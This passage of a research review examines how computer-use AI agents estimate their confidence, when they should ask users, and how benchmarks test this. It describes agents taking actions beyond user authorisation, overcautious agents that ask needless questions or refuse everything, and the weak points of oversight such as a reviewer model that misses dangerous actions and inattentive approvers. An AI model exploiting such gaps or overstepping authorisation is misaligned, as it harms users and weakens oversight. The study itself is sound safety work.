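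Wu and colleagues also tried giving untrained models questions and answers in their prompts. In normal scenes, this lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success rate from 37.8% to 30.5% and made almost no difference to the 32B and 72B models. The researchers conclude that agents struggle to use answers without training. But in normal scenes the agent has nothing to ask, so the drop is better evidence that extra dialogue distracts a small model than that the model can't use a helpful answer.

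### Doubts that a user can settle

If an agent gives a single confidence score, a low score could mean that the request is vague or that the next action is difficult. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking* uses two scores to separate these cases. The first is the agent's confidence that its action will help with the task. The second is its uncertainty about the request, which is 0 if the user has specified everything relevant, 0.5 if at least one preference has been left open, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification if the second score is 0.5 or higher.

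The method uses only a prompt, so it shows what models can do without training. The researcher tested it on text versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half the requests were missing a detail, such as the colour of a product or the place to put a mug. If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version.

| Model | WebShop: questions that were needed (%) | WebShop: vague requests caught (%) | ALFWorld: questions that were needed (%) | ALFWorld: vague requests caught (%) |
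|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.7 | 10.5 | 93.8 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 54.7 | 70.0 | 59.1 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.4 | 82.9 | 73.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.0 | 51.1 | 56.1 | 74.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 71.4 | 72.9 |

Half the requests were vague, so if an agent asked questions at random, about half of them would be needed. In the shop, fewer than half of the questions from GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B were needed, but nearly all of GPT-5.1's questions about household chores were. The F1 score combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of vague requests that led to a question. Averaged over the models, it was about 0.28 higher than with a prompt that asked for a single confidence score.

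Better questions did not lead to more completed tasks. Across all five sets of tasks, the average success rate was 28.6% with the single score and 27.0% with the two numbers. In the altered ALFWorld tasks, DeepSeek detected about as many vague requests with either prompt, but its success rate fell from 54.0% with the single score to 22.9% with the two numbers. The paper suggests that assessing the request uses up reasoning needed for the task. Training might avoid this problem, and the paper cites SAGE-Agent, where training raised a small model's accuracy at clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%.

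Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the interface also helps the agent decide whom to ask. If the museum's user says "Give me record 214 as a file", and the program can produce either a PDF or a spreadsheet, only the user knows which one they want, and the agent can't find out by studying the toolbar. But if the request is clear and the agent doesn't know what the tray does, the user may not know either. They may have delegated the job because they find the program confusing.

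The two-number method does nothing about this second kind of doubt. The agent might report a request doubt of 0 and an action confidence of 0.4, and the rule would still let it click the tray, because only doubt about the request triggers a question. A better rule would have the agent respond to doubt about a control by consulting a source that can resolve it, such as the icon's tooltip, the program's manual or a curator.

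An agent can sometimes turn its doubt about a control into a question about what the user wants. If it thinks the tray might archive the record, it can ask, "Should record 214 stay on the public website?" The user can answer without having seen the toolbar. The agent then knows which outcome to avoid, but it still has to find out what the tray does.

The tests of OS-Kairos and VeriOS mostly hide this problem, because the agent always gets what it needs from the recorded action or the annotated answer. The real-phone test of OS-Kairos is more realistic because a live person had to help, but its tasks came from widely used kinds of app, and a new volunteer at the museum would be a less capable helper.

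### Familiar scenes and new programs

An agent trained to ask may have learned to notice when it doesn't understand something, or it may have learned which situations usually call for a question. Testing it on applications absent from its training would help distinguish these possibilities, but none of these studies of agents that ask included such a test.

Cheng and colleagues split their runs at random, so the apps in the OS-Kairos test also appear in its training data. They also trained the agent on a different dataset, Meta-GUI, which covers 11 phone apps. That agent completed 83.9% of the OS-Kairos test tasks, close to the 88.2% it reached after training on OS-Kairos data. This is encouraging, but the two datasets may share apps. The success rate also counts handovers as correct, so an agent that handed over more steps on new data would still score well.

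To test generalization, VeriOS left out one kind of untrustworthy scene at a time, and the agent still did better than the baseline on the missing kind. It may therefore have learned something broader than a list of scenes. But every kind of scene in the data has some visible or stated reason for caution, such as a permission request or a missing detail, and the museum's toolbar does not. The request there is clear, the program is working and no dialog is open, so an agent trained this way could reasonably classify the scene as normal and click the tray.

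HyperClick comes closer to a test on new software, because its training data came from collections other than ScreenSpot-Pro. Its confidence still separated right clicks from wrong ones on ScreenSpot-Pro. But Zhang and colleagues didn't check which of the benchmark's professional programs also appear in the training data, and the result concerns only where the clicks landed.

The broadest evidence of transfer comes from agents that use tools such as web search and code interpreters. *The Confidence Dichotomy* trained such agents for both accuracy and calibration in a controlled local setting, and reports that the improvement carried over to noisy web searches and mathematical reasoning, so at least part of what they learned was not tied to one kind of task. A computer-use agent might similarly learn to state less confidence when it guesses an icon's function based on other programs. This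 would help with the tray only if the agent's processing distinguishes such a guess from knowledge of the museum's program.

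## How should the stakes of an action change the confidence it needs?

OS-Kairos hands over every step that it scores below 4 for confidence, whether the step opens a menu or deletes a file. A fixed threshold will make an agent ask too often about harmless clicks or too rarely about dangerous ones. A better threshold rises with the harm a mistake would do.

### The basic rule

Let $p$ be the chance that a click does what the agent expects, $L$ the loss if it doesn't, and $c$ the cost of asking the user. Assume for now that the user always knows the answer. Clicking without asking then has an expected loss of $(1-p)L$, while asking always costs $c$. The agent should act only when

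$$(1-p)L < c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose asking one question counts as a loss of 1. Opening the wrong menu might be a loss of 2, because the agent has to close it and try again, so the confidence needed to act without asking is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A wrong deletion that nobody can undo might be a loss of 1,000, which raises the threshold to 0.999. An agent that is 95% sure should therefore open the menu, because the expected loss is only 0.1, but ask before deleting, because the expected loss there is 50.

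The agent may also have a reversible way to test its belief, such as resting the pointer on an icon to see its name. Suppose the test adds a loss of 0.1 and always shows whether the agent is right. The agent then clicks if it is right and asks if it is not. Its expected loss is $0.1 + (1-p)c$, where $p$ is its confidence and $c$ is the loss from asking. At 95% confidence and $c = 1$, the expected loss is 0.15.

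| Action | Click at once | Ask | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a menu ($L$ = 2) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Delete a file ($L$ = 1,000) | 50.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

Testing is the best choice before a deletion only if the test is reliable. If the agent misinterprets the icon's name in one in 20 cases where its belief is wrong, the expected loss from testing before a deletion rises to 2.65, and the agent should ask instead.

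A real click can also serve as a test if the agent can undo it. In the museum's tray, for example, a second click restores the record. But someone has to notice a mistake before it can be undone, and many of the mistakes that Hu and colleagues studied went unnoticed for a long time.

### An older rule for office software

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

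Horvitz assigned a utility $u$ to each of four outcomes. The system either acts ($A$) or doesn't ($\neg A$), and the user either has the goal ($G$) or doesn't ($\neg G$). Acting and not acting are equally good when the probability of the goal is

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A, \neg G) - u(A, \neg G)}{[u(\neg A, \neg G) - u(A, \neg G)] + [u(A, G) - u(\neg A, G)]}.$$

The numerator is the harm done by an unwanted action, and the second bracket in the denominator is the benefit of a wanted one. Replacing "not acting" with "asking" gives the rule for clicks. A right click has a utility of 0, a wrong click has a utility of $-L$, and asking has a utility of $-c$ whether the click would have been right or wrong, so the threshold is $p^* = (L-c)/L = 1 - c/L$.

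LookOut could open the calendar, ask the user first, or do nothing, so it needed two thresholds for the probability that the user wanted the calendar. Suppose opening it has a utility of 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, asking has 0.8 and 0.7, and doing nothing has 0.3 and 0.9. LookOut should then do nothing below a probability of 0.29, ask between 0.29 and 0.78, and open the calendar above 0.78. The thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted calendar is more annoying when the user is absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold for opening it. LookOut also let users enter their own utilities or thresholds.

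LookOut could be wrong about what the user wanted, but its designers knew what opening a calendar would do. A computer-use agent may not know what its action will do, which makes both $p$ and $L$ harder to estimate.

### What overconfidence costs

Suppose an agent states 95% confidence in clicks that are right only 60% of the time. If a wrong click causes a loss of $L$, the agent calculates an expected loss of $0.05L$ per click, but the true figure is $0.4L$.

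| Loss from a mistake | Loss the agent expects | What the agent does | True expected loss of clicking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | clicks | 0.8 | click |
| 10 | 0.5 | clicks | 4 | ask |
| 1,000 | 50 | asks | 400 | ask |

In this example, overconfidence leads to the wrong decision only when the loss from a mistake is between 2.5 and 20. Below 2.5, clicking is right even at 60% accuracy, and above 20, even 95% confidence is too low for the agent to act. But if the agent stated 99.95% confidence for the same clicks, it would go ahead with the deletion, at a true expected loss of 400, rather than ask a question at a loss of 1.

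A threshold of 0.999 is also hard to justify with data. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one accepted click in 1,000 is wrong, a developer would need 2,995 accepted clicks with no errors. SafeGround's results use an error limit of 34%, far above that 0.1%. At a 34% error rate, clicking is better than asking only if a mistake is less than about three times as bad as having to ask a question.

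### When the agent also misjudges the stakes

An agent that misreads a control can get both numbers in the rule wrong at once. To estimate $L$ for the museum's tray, the agent has to consider what the tray might do if it doesn't download the record. If $P(f)$ is the probability of each possible function $f$ and $\ell(f)$ is the loss it would cause, the expected loss of a click is

$$\sum_f P(f)\,\ell(f).$$

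Suppose an unwanted printout counts as a loss of 2 and taking the record off the public website counts as a loss of 200. If the agent gives "download" a probability of 90%, "print" 7% and "archive" 3%, the expected loss from clicking is 0.07 × 2 + 0.03 × 200 = 6.14, so it should ask. If it still gives "download" 90% but gives "print" 9.9% and "archive" 0.1%, the expected loss is about 0.40, and it should click.

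The agent is 90% confident in both cases, so a single confidence score can't distinguish them. The decision depends on the small probability of the harmful function, and an agent in an unfamiliar program has little basis for estimating it. If the agent doesn't consider archiving, it will weigh only the risks of a download, such as a duplicate file.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. It lists "honest mistakes", in which the agent misjudges how much an action will affect, as one cause of dangerous actions. For example, the agent may think that a shared resource exists only for testing, so deleting it seems correct and low-stakes.

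An agent that misreads a control also tends to misjudge the stakes of using it, so a second estimate of the stakes helps only if it doesn't depend on the agent's reading. Suppose an agent mistakes 20 destructive controls for harmless ones in a month. A check that misses one destructive control in ten, independently of the agent's mistakes, would miss about two of them. If the agent estimated the stakes itself, it could miss all 20.

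### Lists, second models and users

A fixed list of risky actions is the simplest alternative to the agent's own estimate. OpenAI sorted the actions of Operator, its 2025 computer-use agent, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. The *Operator System Card* gives financial transactions and sending emails as examples of actions that need safeguards such as explicit confirmation.

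Someone or something still has to recognise that a particular click will send an email. If the agent does this itself and misreads the button, the list won't stop the click. A harness could instead search the accessibility tree for names such as "Delete" or "Pay". This doesn't rely on the agent's understanding, but it would miss an unnamed tray icon and probably the "Clear" item that empties a record.

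Lists of which actions need a check work better for Claude Code than for computer-use agents. The name of a Claude Code tool indicates what it can do, whereas the same kind of click on a screen can open a menu or destroy a record. Claude Code can read and search files without a check because those tools can't change anything. It can also edit files inside the project, where the user can review changes through version control.

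Claude Code sends most other actions to a second model. This model receives the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a bad action. In the museum example, it wouldn't receive the agent's false statement that the tray downloads records.

In Anthropic's tests, the second model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

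This design would be hard to apply to clicks. The text of a command usually shows what it does, but a click at (612, 88) can't be interpreted without the screenshot. A second model that sees the screenshot, or a guard such as SeerGuard, may misread the tray too.

The user can also set the stakes, for example by stating in advance that record 214 must stay on the public website. But users don't always keep such protections in place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users have run the agent without permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands.

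### What developers require now

In developers' current documentation, whether an action needs approval depends mainly on its risk. Google's *Computer use*, the documentation for its Gemini models, describes an internal safety system that can label a proposed action as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked. The Chinese edition, *计算机使用*, says that an action needs confirmation when it may be risky.

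Anthropic has moved away from asking users to approve each action. Since August 2026, a second model has reviewed actions by default in new Claude Code sessions for individual and team subscribers. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, taking into account what the user has authorised. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. In October, Anthropic announced a similar default for most Claude apps.

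In all these descriptions, the trigger is what the action might do, not how sure the agent is that it understands the control. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division in its review of eleven agents and the design choices involved. It lists risk and permission to proceed under user control, but puts the model's uncertainty under explainability, as something an agent might show the user.

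Rules based on risk alone in effect treat every click as equally likely to be right. If the probability $p$ that a click is right is always 0.9, the agent should ask whenever a mistake would be more than 10 times as bad as interrupting the user with a question. This is sensible for payments and deletions, because hardly any confidence score is reliable enough to justify skipping the question. But it gives no protection when a high-stakes action looks low-stakes, as the tray does, which is when a sign that the agent is unsure about the control would be most useful.

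### When users want to be asked

Blind people have particular reason to want an agent that asks good questions, because they can't glance at the screen to see what it is doing. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) first had four blind or low-vision people use an ordinary web agent for a week. The agent often picked one of several valid options without mentioning the others. In 95% of the such cases discussed in interviews, participants hadn't realised there was a choice, so they couldn't have known when to interrupt.

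Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses for such choices. At each step, it generates questions about whether the request is ambiguous and answers them from the screen and the history. If it finds an ambiguity, it gathers enough detail for the user to make an informed choice, then asks.

The researchers tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause at a particular step.

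| | Morae | OpenAI's Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses that were correct (%) | 59.7 | 58.7 |
| Required pauses made (%) | 69.8 | 59.1 |
| Success when a pause was required (%) | 65.6 | 50.8 |
| Success when no pause was required (%) | 44.8 | 55.5 |

Morae made more of the required pauses, but about two in five of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early. It also did worse than Operator on tasks that needed no pause.

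In a study with ten blind or low-vision users, tasks took an average of 129 seconds with Morae and 87 seconds with Operator. But users completed more tasks with Morae, an average of 5.5 compared with 3.9, and all ten preferred it. These results can't be attributed to Morae's pauses alone, because Morae also gave spoken and audible feedback, while Operator showed its work as a video stream that screen readers couldn't easily use.

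Morae pauses over questions about the user's preferences, not about what a control does, and its rule for pausing does not depend on the stakes. One participant wanted it to show a confidence score, and another wanted it to let users choose how often it paused. Peng and colleagues propose that future versions use a graded score, with payment dialogs triggering a pause more readily than scrolling.

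*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight blind people who used a GPT-5-based agent for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs. The agent fully completed 52.5% of them. Participants wanted it to check with them before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting content or changing settings. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Some limited the risk themselves by never giving the agent banking tasks or passwords.

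An agent has to know which clicks are important before it can require more confidence for them. Kodandaram and colleagues found that in 17% of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts, it relied on a learned procedure instead of the screen. For example, commands that worked in Word sometimes failed in OneNote because the agent followed Word's procedure there. An agent that assumes a button does the same thing as in another program will probably also assume it carries the same risk.

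### When users stop reading

The basic rule assumed that a question always prevents the mistake. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove inattention. A controlled study provides better evidence. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

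The second model blocked 89% of the same commands and missed only six that people had caught. These are the developer's own results, published to support a change in its product. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be with their own files. The commands were written as text, so the study doesn't show how well people or models would judge a click on an unfamiliar icon.

If the person catches only a fraction $k$ of mistakes, asking is worthwhile only when

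$$(1-p)\,k\,L > c.$$

For a mistake with a loss of 10, asking an attentive user is worthwhile whenever the agent's confidence is below 0.9. Asking a user who catches 13.6% of mistakes is worthwhile only when it is below about 0.26. For the deletion at 95% confidence, asking a user who catches 17% of mistakes lowers the expected loss from 50 to 42.5, including the loss from the question itself. If the user catches only 5% of mistakes, the expected loss is still 48.5. If users become less attentive because of needless questions, each one also makes the next question less useful, an effect that a fixed $c$ leaves out.

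Users seem to examine plans more closely than individual permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, or users may pay more attention to plans because they see them less often. A plan also describes what the agent intends to achieve, which a user can judge more easily than a command.

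## How can one test whether agents know what they do not know?

A rule for when an agent should ask for help is only as reliable as the confidence score it uses, and researchers have mostly tested those scores on benchmarks designed to measure how accurately agents click on a target. A test of whether agents know what they do not know has to include interface controls that the agent misunderstands, and record the agent's confidence before it clicks.

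### What a valid test needs

The tester has to know what each control does in order to tell whether an agent's belief about the museum's tray is true.

A test must record the agent's belief and its confidence before the agent acts, because the next screen may reveal the answer.

The test needs some controls whose function the agent couldn't have learned in training. If the agent has seen every control before, it will misread few of them, leaving little evidence of whether its confidence is lower when it is wrong.

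The agent also needs a real option to abstain. The prompt must mention abstaining, the action format must allow it, and the scoring must reward it when it is right. In *OSWorld-Science*, an agent can end a task by declaring failure, but the score depends only on the files and application state it leaves behind. Stopping honestly therefore earns the same zero as producing a wrong file, and because unfinished work can earn partial credit, guessing has a higher expected score.

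Finally, abstaining too often has to cost something, or the best strategy is never to click.

The main kinds of existing test each meet only some of these needs.

| Kind of test | True function known | Belief recorded first | Function new to the agent | Real option to abstain | Cost for needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click benchmarks | no | no | rarely | rarely | yes |
| Knowledge questions | yes | answer only | rarely | rarely | yes |
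| Impossible instructions | partly | no | rarely | usually | only with workable items |
| Full tasks | end result only | no | sometimes | sometimes | yes |

Click benchmarks, such as those Kumar and colleagues used, count any click inside the target's box as correct, whatever the agent thought the control would do. Knowledge questions, such as those in GUI Knowledge Bench, reveal what the agent believes but not how sure it is. Impossible instructions test whether the agent notices a faulty request, which it can do even when it understands every control on the screen. Full tasks show whether the agent finishes the job, but a failure could come from bad aim, a bad plan or a misread control.

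### Refusing to click what isn't there

Some click benchmarks include refusal items, whose instructions refer to something that isn't on the screen. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes 54 of these among the 564 items of OSWorld-G. In one, the instruction is to open Firefox, but the screenshot contains no sign of Firefox. Eight of the 13 models tested never refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, correctly refusing 21 of the 54 items.

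Training on refusals hardly helped Xie and colleagues' model Jedi, which refused only four of the 54 items. Its training data included more than 2.6 million examples that paired an instruction with an unrelated screenshot. The mismatch between a screenshot and an instruction from a different program may be too obvious to teach a model to notice a missing browser icon.

*VenusBench-GD* includes 900 refusal items among its 6,166. Its builders took instructions that matched a control and changed the control's type, text, position or appearance until nothing on the screen matched the instruction. The prompt tells the model to answer [-1, -1] if the task is infeasible. The table gives percentages for some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, and for a hypothetical agent that refuses everything.

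| Model | Impossible items refused | Basic items located | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 78.1 | 75.8 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.8 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| UI-Venus-Ground-72B | 51.3 | 83.1 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.7 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| Holo1.5-72B | 0.0 | 85.2 | 62.9 |
| Always refuses | 100.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |

Holo1.5-72B locates basic items best and never refuses. Thirteen of the 18 models specialised in interfaces also score zero on refusals. Some may be unable to produce an answer as unusual as [-1, -1] after training on ordinary coordinates. A refusal also counts only if it exactly follows the format set in the prompt.

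The changed instructions wrongly describe a control's appearance or location, but not its function. An agent could therefore correctly refuse every one of them and still misread the museum's tray.

### How an agent that always refuses can look good

The imaginary agent would have the best refusal score in the table and would beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro overall. It would get 900 of 2,707 items right on the benchmark's three advanced tasks, which include refusal. GTA1-32B also got 900 right, with no correct refusals, and 15 of the other 17 specialised models did worse.

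A refusal score on impossible items means little without the score on workable ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B refused 78.1% of the impossible items and located 75.8% of the basic ones, so it can have refused at most 24.2% of the basic items and must be telling the two kinds apart. GPT-4o refused 43% of the impossible items but located only 6.6% of the basic ones. It may have refused up to 93.4% of the basic items, so its refusals on impossible items could be ordinary reluctance to answer.

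The same problem affects ConflictGUI's overall score. The correct response is to stop in 1,696 of its 3,496 test items, so an agent that always stopped would score 48.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model when given no reminder, scored 46.2%. Huang and colleagues separately report success on workable instructions, where an agent that always stopped would score zero.

Some OSWorld tasks are infeasible, for instance because the program lacks the requested feature, and an agent passes them by declaring failure. This is closer to real use, since the agent may have to search the menus to find out that a feature is missing. But an agent that gives up whenever it gets stuck would also pass these tasks, without recognising anything about the program. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o on its own completed 5.0% of OSWorld's tasks. An agent that immediately gave up on every task would match that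 score if one task in 20 were infeasible.

A single score for both abilities doesn't fully solve this. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), which studies agents that call software tools rather than click, gives credit only for stopping on an infeasible task or completing a feasible one. GPT-5.5 averages 61.2% over four sets of tasks, with results from 37.1% to 81.7%. An agent that always stopped would get a score equal to the share of infeasible tasks, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

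An average score can also hide a failure to refuse. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a single average for each model on VenusBench-GD, and a model that located every real target but never refused would score 85.4%. A clearer summary is the refusal rate on impossible items minus the refusal rate on workable ones, which is zero for an agent that always refuses and for one that never does.

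### Changing the interface

To find out what agents do with controls they can't have learned, researchers can alter existing software or build their own. Most alterations change only the appearance. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) changes the look of saved web pages while preserving the target. It also rewrites instructions to describe the target's position relative to something else instead of naming the target. *GlassGround* (2026) lists other recent tests that move the target or cover it with windows. These tests can show that an agent depends on a familiar layout, but they don't change what the right control does.

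*Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares agents on an original interface and a version redesigned to be easier for agents to operate. It measures task success, efficiency and types of error. The same comparison would work with a deliberately misleading version.

*OSExpert* (2026) tests agents on MiniWord, a word processor its researchers built with an unusual layout and icons so that agents couldn't rely on conventions from similar programs. The benchmark also includes Tableau, a data-visualisation program that the researchers believe is rare in training data. Existing agents reached only about 10% on the benchmark's long tasks. Testers know every control in a program they built themselves, but any word processor has to save, print and make text bold, so an agent can still guess a lot from experience.

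Testing on software released after a model's training has a similar weakness, because new programs reuse old icons. The software also stops being new once the next model trains on it.

### Controls with hidden behaviour

*Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by changing the hidden behaviour from one trial to the next. Its benchmark, LatentGUIWorld, has six short tasks with 150 trials each.

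In one task, ten identical objects each hide a message, and the agent has to click the one with a given message. Moving the pointer onto an object reveals its message. The messages change order each time, so the agent has to check rather than rely on memory.

Another task is to drag a shape into its matching outline. In the ordinary version, the shape moves exactly as far as the pointer. In the altered version, the pointer stays at the centre of the screen while the view moves, and the shape moves by

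$$\text{shape's movement} = g \times \text{agent's movement}.$$

The multiplier $g$ varies between trials and the agent can't see it. If $g$ is 2, a movement of 100 pixels carries the shape 200 pixels. An agent can work this out from one small trial movement. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Agent | Ten hidden messages | Ordinary drag | Altered drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.0 |
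| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen-CUA | 92.7 | 99.3 | 0.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 8.7 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 8.0 | 59.3 | 0.0 |

The strongest agents always found the right message, so they do check when ten identical objects make their ignorance obvious. UI-TARS and GUI-Owl did about as well as an agent that clicks one of the ten at random. Yet *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) reports that another version of GUI-Owl leads GUI Knowledge Bench with 75.5%, ahead of o3's 73.3%. Evidently, an agent can know a lot about common controls and still fail to check an unknown one.

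The altered drag is more like the museum's tray, because a familiar action has an unfamiliar effect. But agents' near-total failure on it has several possible causes. The altered version changes the viewpoint as well as the multiplier, and the target sometimes starts off the screen. On a related task, Lu and colleagues also saw agents notice the unexpected response and adjust, but still fail to stop in the right place.

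They then added two sentences to GPT-6 Astra's instructions, telling it to explore first and explaining that the view would move with it. On 50 trials, its successes at the altered drag rose from one to 11. Some of the original failures therefore came from not exploring or not recognising the situation, but the hint addressed both problems at once, so the result does not separate the two causes. The model still failed 39 trials.

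Agents can learn to handle such controls. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on demonstrations of the six tasks, and it succeeded at 41.3% of the altered drags, then 92.0% after further training by trial and error. These results don't show that it could handle a different kind of strange control, because it had practised on the same kinds of task.

LatentGUIWorld scores only whether the agent succeeds. It doesn't record what the agent expected or how sure it was, and an agent that stopped to report an oddly behaving pointer would fail the trial.

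### A paired test

A better test could use two versions of the museum's program with the same layout. In the familiar version, every icon does what it does in most software. In the swapped version, some icons do something different, including the tray icon, which archives records.

The swapped version needs a visible clue, because no agent could doubt one version more than the other if they looked identical until the click. For example, captions on a few neighbouring icons could show that this program doesn't follow the usual conventions, while the tray stays uncaptioned. The tester should also shuffle the swapped functions between trials, as Lu and colleagues did with the messages, so that the agent can't learn that the tray always archives.

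Suppose each of the three agents below sees 100 controls in the familiar version and 100 in the swapped one. For each control, the agent first says what the control will do and how confident it is in that prediction, then either clicks or asks. All three agents are right about 90 controls in the familiar version and 20 in the swapped one, so they know the same amount about the controls. The numbers are invented.

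| Agent | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, swapped | Questions | Wrong clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.90 | 0.30 | 90 | 10 |
| Blanket caution | 0.30 | 0.30 | 200 | 0 |
| Blanket confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 90 |

Only the agent with self-knowledge loses confidence when its accuracy falls. It asks about 10 familiar controls and 80 swapped ones, and 80 of these 90 questions prevent a wrong click. The cautious agent makes no wrong clicks, but 110 of its questions are unnecessary.

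If the penalty is 1 for a question and 5 for a wrong click, the total penalties are 140 for the agent with self-knowledge, 200 for the cautious agent and 450 for the confident agent. If the penalty for a wrong click rises above 11 and the penalty for a question stays at 1, the cautious agent does best. The tester should therefore publish the numbers of questions and wrong clicks, so that developers can apply their own penalties.

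An agent could also pass by noticing only that the program is odd. Suppose it gives every familiar control a confidence of 0.9 and every swapped one 0.3. Its AUROC is 0.85 over all 200 controls but 0.50 within each version, because the agent cannot tell which controls it has misread. The tester should calculate both AUROCs. Hathidara similarly compares successful and failed attempts at the same whole task, which removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others.

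Adding instructions that describe what the target looks like would make the results easier to interpret. Xie and colleagues rewrote OSWorld-G's instructions so that following them takes no knowledge of software. For example, they changed "Open the filter function for search settings" to an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon beside the search settings bar. Models generally did better on the rewritten instructions. If an agent in the paired test misses the tray even when told to click the tray-shaped icon, its aim is at fault.

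Asking for a prediction may also make the agent more careful, much as the reminder did in ConflictGUI. The tester could leave the question out of half the trials and see whether the agent clicks more readily without it.

### Scoring the step or the outcome

Several actions can be right at the same step. The museum's user could download the file through the File menu, a right-click menu or a keyboard shortcut, and resting the pointer on the tray first is sensible even though it downloads nothing. A test that accepts only one recorded action would count the others as errors, so an agent with low confidence in them would look well calibrated. Hathidara therefore trains confidence on whether the whole attempt succeeds.

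Checking only the final outcome can miss mistakes. An agent that archives record 214 by mistake, notices and restores it may still finish with the right file, even though the record was off the public website for a while. An agent can also succeed by luck while holding a false belief about what it clicked. Lu and colleagues use a stricter test in which the agent rotates part of a picture into line and is scored on its first release of the mouse button, regardless of later corrections. This scoring suits irreversible actions, but it would be unfair to an agent that opens a menu just to see what it contains.

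In a program built for the test, the tester can score the agent's prediction of what a control will do. If the agent predicts that the tray icon will download the record and it archives the record, the prediction is wrong, even if there are other ways to get the file or the agent later recovers. The tester can score the final outcome separately to find out whether the agent made good use of its doubts.
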